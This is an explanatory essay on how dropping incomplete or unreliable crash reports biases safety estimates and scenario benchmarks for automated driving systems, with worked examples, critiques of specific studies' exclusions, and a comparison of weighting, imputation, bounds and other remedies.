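Suppose a researcher has reports on 100 crashes and wants to know how often an ADS would fail (that is, collide) in the same situations. The failure counts below are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

| Crash type | Crashes | Incomplete reports | ADS failure rate | Failures in all crashes | Failures in crashes with complete reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
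| Rear-end | 60 | 6 | 5% | 3 | 2.7 |
| Intersection | 40 | 16 | 30% | 12 | 7.2 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 15% | 15 | 9.9 |

The true failure rate is 15%. If the researcher discards the 22 incomplete reports, 9.9 failures remain in 78 crashes, or 12.7%. The ADS looks safer only because discarding those reports reduces the share of intersection crashes in the sample from 40% to 31%.

Exclusion can also reverse a ranking. A second ADS that fails in 10% of the rear-end crashes and 20% of the intersection crashes has a true failure rate of 14%, which makes it better than the first. On the 78 complete reports, its rate is 13.1%, and it ranks below the first.

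The researcher can correct for this by weighting each crash type back to its original share. Each of the 54 remaining rear-end crashes counts as 60/54, or 1.11 crashes, and each of the 24 remaining intersection crashes counts as 40/24, or 1.67. The result is 15% again. This works because, within each crash type, the ADS fails equally often whether or not the report is complete.

Suppose that many of the intersection reports are incomplete because something blocked the drivers' view and nobody could say what had happened. Blocked views are also hard for the ADS, which fails in 50% of those 16 crashes. The true rate is then 18.2%, but weighting still gives 15%, and nothing in the 78 complete reports would reveal the error.

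If a researcher assumes nothing about the 22 missing cases, the ADS could fail in anywhere from none to all of them, so the overall failure rate could be between 9.9% and 31.9%.

### When exclusion is harmless

*Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard terms for these situations. Data are "missing at random" if facts the analyst can see, such as the crash type, explain any difference between the complete and incomplete records. If some difference remains, as with the blocked views, the data are "missing not at random". An analyst can't tell which applies from the data alone and has to judge from knowing how people write the reports.

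Excluding unreliable reports is safe more often than many researchers think. In the first version of the example, reporting the two failure rates separately, as 5% and 30%, gets both right without any weighting. More generally, Hughes and colleagues explain that most regression models give unbiased results from complete records if completeness doesn't depend on the outcome once the model has accounted for the other factors.

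For example, suppose drivers who were speeding tend not to give their speed, and an analyst wants to know how speed affects the chance of injury. Dropping the reports without a speed needn't distort the answer, but standard methods of filling the gaps would probably insert speeds that are too low. Dropping reports is safe only if their completeness doesn't depend on the injury, and in crash data it often does, because serious crashes get more attention. Logistic regression, a common method, can tolerate some dependence on a yes-or-no outcome. But if the analyst made that outcome by dividing a scale in two, as is usual with "injured or not", this exception doesn't hold when completeness depends on the scale.

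### What two scenario benchmarks left out

The 52 simulated crashes in the TRACE benchmark include 23 front-to-front collisions and 19 angle collisions, but only three front-to-rear collisions and no sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. Only 16 happened at intersections. All involve exactly two vehicles, so none involve cyclists or a single car hitting a tree. Much of this is because the crashes come from a census of fatal crashes, and head-on collisions are unusually deadly. Robotaxi crashes are very different. In 54% of the 1,477 that *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* analyzed, the automated vehicle was stopped or parked.

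Salsabil and Elbaum say that the crash types missing from the benchmark were also missing from their initial batch of 100 reports, so their filters didn't remove them. This is quite plausible for rare types, because a type that makes up 1% of eligible crashes has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 100 reports.

The filters may still have changed the proportions of the other types. The paper lists the 48 exclusions by reason, not by crash type, so front-to-front collisions could have made up from 23% to 71% of the batch. Excluding the 17 crashes on bridges, in tunnels and on similar structures is a likely source of bias, since many were probably near freeway interchanges, where vehicles seldom meet head-on. If Salsabil and Elbaum published the case numbers of all 100 reports, anyone could settle the question by looking up the collision types in NHTSA's public files.

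In Txt2Sce, Ji and colleagues deliberately made a much larger cut. They used a keyword search to remove rear-end crashes from 387 California reports, which left 180. This excluded 53% of the reports, including most or all of a type of crash that is very common among automated vehicles. Depending on the keywords, the search may also have removed a sideswipe whose narrative mentioned a "rear bumper" and kept a rear-end crash in which a van "made contact from behind".

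Ji and colleagues then grouped similar crashes, kept one from each group, and dropped the simplest cases, leaving 33 scenarios. This is a sensible way to look for software faults, since forty nearly identical tests take a lot of resources and add little. But a situation that occurred forty times now counts the same as one that occurred once. If Ji and colleagues published the size of each group, other researchers could weight the scenarios by frequency.

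Weighting can't correct for the excluded rear-end crashes, because none remain in the data. To account for them, outsiders would need a list of the 207 discarded reports, noting whether the automated vehicle had been stopped, slowing or moving steadily. The omission may matter even for finding faults. Autoware had frequent rear-end crashes in the simulations despite the exclusion, which Ji and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in how it tracks moving objects and predicts their motion.

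### What studies of the federal files left out

Yan, Huang and He, in *A Comparison of Patterns and Contributing Factors of ADAS and ADS involved Crashes*, lost most of their data before the analysis began. They used the SGO files up to November 2022:

| Stage | Level 2 reports | ADS reports |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 1,374 | 475 |
| After removing repeated versions | 697 | 357 |
| After removing redacted narratives | 142 | 277 |
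| After removing vague narratives and remaining duplicates | 92 | 110 |
| Of these, no missing values | 4 | 44 |

Level 2 crashes made up two thirds of the reports after the first step but less than half of the final sample, mostly because of redactions. If one large carmaker redacts every narrative, the Level 2 results describe only its competitors' cars. Readers could check for this if Yan and colleagues gave the number of reports from each company at each stage. They could also compare injuries, speeds and contact areas between the kept and discarded reports, since those fields stay public.

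Dropping every report with a missing value would have left only four Level 2 crashes, so Yan and colleagues filled the gaps with MissForest, a program that predicts each missing value from the other columns. They compared the distribution of each variable before and after, and found little change. This is weak evidence that the predictions are accurate, because a program that learns from the known values tends to produce similar ones, whether or not the missing values were similar. If companies had mostly left out high speeds, for example, correct estimates would have changed the distribution more.

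Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, used a cruder method on 2,380 records from the same source. They dropped variables that were missing in more than half of the records, filled gaps in the remaining numeric variables with each variable's most common value, and entered "Unknown" for missing categorical values. If 60 of 100 reports gave a speed and 20 of those gave 0 mph, the most common value, filling the 40 gaps with zero would raise the share of cars recorded as stationary from 33% to 60%.

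Marking missing details as "unknown" is more honest, but it can mislead a program that sorts crashes into groups, like the one Yan and colleagues used. In their sample, 96% of Level 2 reports were missing at least one detail, compared with 60% of ADS reports. A group of crashes with many unknowns may therefore reflect who filed the reports more than what happened on the road.

Excluding even a few reports can matter when the outcome is rare. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* started with 1,520 distinct ADS crashes and dropped 43 because the injury label was invalid or a necessary variable was missing. Those 43 were under 3% of the total, but only 32 of the remaining crashes involved a moderate or worse injury. Without a description of the dropped crashes, the share of all 1,520 with such an injury could be anywhere from 2.1%, if none of the 43 had one, to 4.9%, if all of them did. A short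 table of the dropped crashes, with the reason for each exclusion and any injury information in the reports, would narrow that range considerably.

Exclusion can also make a prediction task look easier than it is. *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025), which tests how well language models identify a driver's hazardous action, removed 282,573 Michigan records, about 15%, in which the officer had coded the action as "other" or "unknown". These probably include many of the crashes that were hardest to classify. A model's accuracy on the remaining records is weak evidence of how it would do on those crashes, which are presumably the ones an agency would most want help with. The researchers could measure the difference by having people label a few hundred of the removed records and testing the model on them.

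Jang comes closest to reporting exclusions the way all these studies should. The paper gives the number of reports left after each step and explains how the exclusions overlap: 38 events were not crashes, 11 were on private property, and in 174 the ADS was not engaged, but five reports met two of these criteria, so 218 were excluded in total. At this stage, Jang also removed a crash only if the narrative showed that it didn't belong, and kept it if the narrative lacked the relevant details. That rule probably keeps a few crashes that don't belong, but it prevents crashes from being excluded because their narratives are vague.

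### The alternatives and what they assume

| Method | What the analyst does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Drops doubtful reports | The dropped crashes resemble the rest |
| Weighting | Counts underrepresented types more heavily | Within each type, the dropped crashes resemble the rest, and some of each type remain |
| Imputation | Estimates missing values from known ones | The known facts explain how the missing values differ |
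| Bounds | Calculates the best and worst cases | Nothing about the missing cases |
| Range of values | Runs a scenario with many plausible values | The true value lies within the range |
| Reliability label | Keeps doubtful reports but marks them | The label reflects how accurate the report is |

**Weighting** requires knowing the true share of each type, which often has to come from another source. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*, wanted to simulate rear-end crashes representative of the whole United States. One of their sources covered only crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and another, from Germany, only crashes with injuries. Minor bumps had to come from a third, a study that continuously recorded more than 3,300 ordinary cars and supplied 116 crashes recorded by the striking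 car. They weighted the combined data to produce 5,000 simulated crashes of all severities, but the minor ones are based on far fewer real crashes than that.

Crash statistics have long used **imputation**. In 2001, FARS had no blood alcohol result for about 58% of the people whose drinking was of interest, mainly drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Blood Alcohol Concentration (BAC) Values in FARS* (Subramanian and Utter, 2003) describes how NHTSA estimates the missing results from facts such as the time of day, the person's age and the officer's opinion about drinking. Excluding these people would probably exaggerate how common drinking was, because the missing results are more likely than the known ones to be zero.

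NHTSA fills each gap ten times with different plausible values, then analyzes all ten versions of the data. This method, multiple imputation, carries the uncertainty of the guesses into the result:

T = U + (1 + 1/m) × B

T is the total variance of the result, U is the average of the variances within the versions, B is the variance between the versions' results, and m is the number of versions. In the 100-crash example, a failure rate of 15% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points from chance alone. If ten imputed versions gave rates that varied with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the standard error would rise to about 4.1 percentage points, an increase that an analyst who fills each gap only once would miss.

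Subramanian and Utter tested the method by hiding a quarter of the known results. The estimated share of drivers who had been drinking was within one percentage point of the true share in each of the five years they list. They interpreted this cautiously because real results, unlike the ones they hid, don't go missing at random.

They also found that a blank in the drinking field on a police report meant different things in different states. In some, an officer left it blank because there was no sign of alcohol. They therefore treated "missing" as a separate answer, which they admit was "not fully satisfactory". The same problem would arise with robotaxi reports if one operator left a field blank to mean "no" and another to mean "we don't know".

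NHTSA also imputes unknown values in CRSS, so a human baseline from CRSS may contain estimates where the robotaxi data have blanks. Researchers who compare the two should specify which version of the human data they used.

**Bounds** are the safest choice but often too wide to be useful, like the range of 9.9% to 31.9%. An analyst can narrow them with a moderate assumption. For example, if the ADS fails between half and twice as often in the missing crashes as in the complete ones of the same type, the overall rate lies between about 12% and 20%.

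The analyst can also work backward from a claim. Suppose a company says its system fails in fewer than 20% of the 100 crashes. If the rear-end figures are right, the claim is false only if the system fails in more than 61% of the 16 missing intersection crashes, about twice its rate in the other intersection crashes. Readers can then judge whether that is likely. Medical researchers call this a tipping-point analysis, and it would suit safety claims about robotaxis well because it doesn't require anyone to know the missing values.

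**Running a scenario over a range of values** lets a test builder keep a report that lacks a number. In the earlier left turn, the robotaxi needs 3.0 seconds to cross and the oncoming car starts 60 meters away. If the report doesn't give the oncoming car's speed, the builder could run the test at every 5 mph from 25 to 60. The robotaxi gets across when the car is going 40 mph or slower and is hit when it is going 45 mph or faster. These results are more useful than a single pass or fail, and a later recording of the true speed would show which one applies. But four collisions in eight runs don't mean a 50% chance of a collision, because the eight speeds aren't equally likely.

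The range of values tested also has to be realistic. For rain, Txt2Sce picks a tire friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.5. At the low end, which is closer to packed snow, a car needs two and a half times as far to stop as at the high end. A system that fails only at the low end may have no problem with ordinary rain. Recorder data from similar crashes would give a better range than round numbers. The number of runs also grows quickly, since eight speeds, five starting distances and two road surfaces already require 80.

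**Reliability labels** keep every crash in the data and let users decide which reports to trust. A benchmark could mark each value as recorded, reported or assumed, and give results with and without the doubtful cases. The benchmark's builder should assign the labels before running any tests, so that nobody can downgrade a report because a system failed on it.

Even then, the results need careful interpretation. In the first version of the 100-crash example, the ADS fails in 12.7% of the crashes with complete reports and 23% of those with incomplete ones. This difference comes from the mix of crash types, since 16 of the 22 incomplete reports concern intersections and the failure rates within each crash type are identical. It therefore doesn't show that bad reports produce unfairly hard tests.
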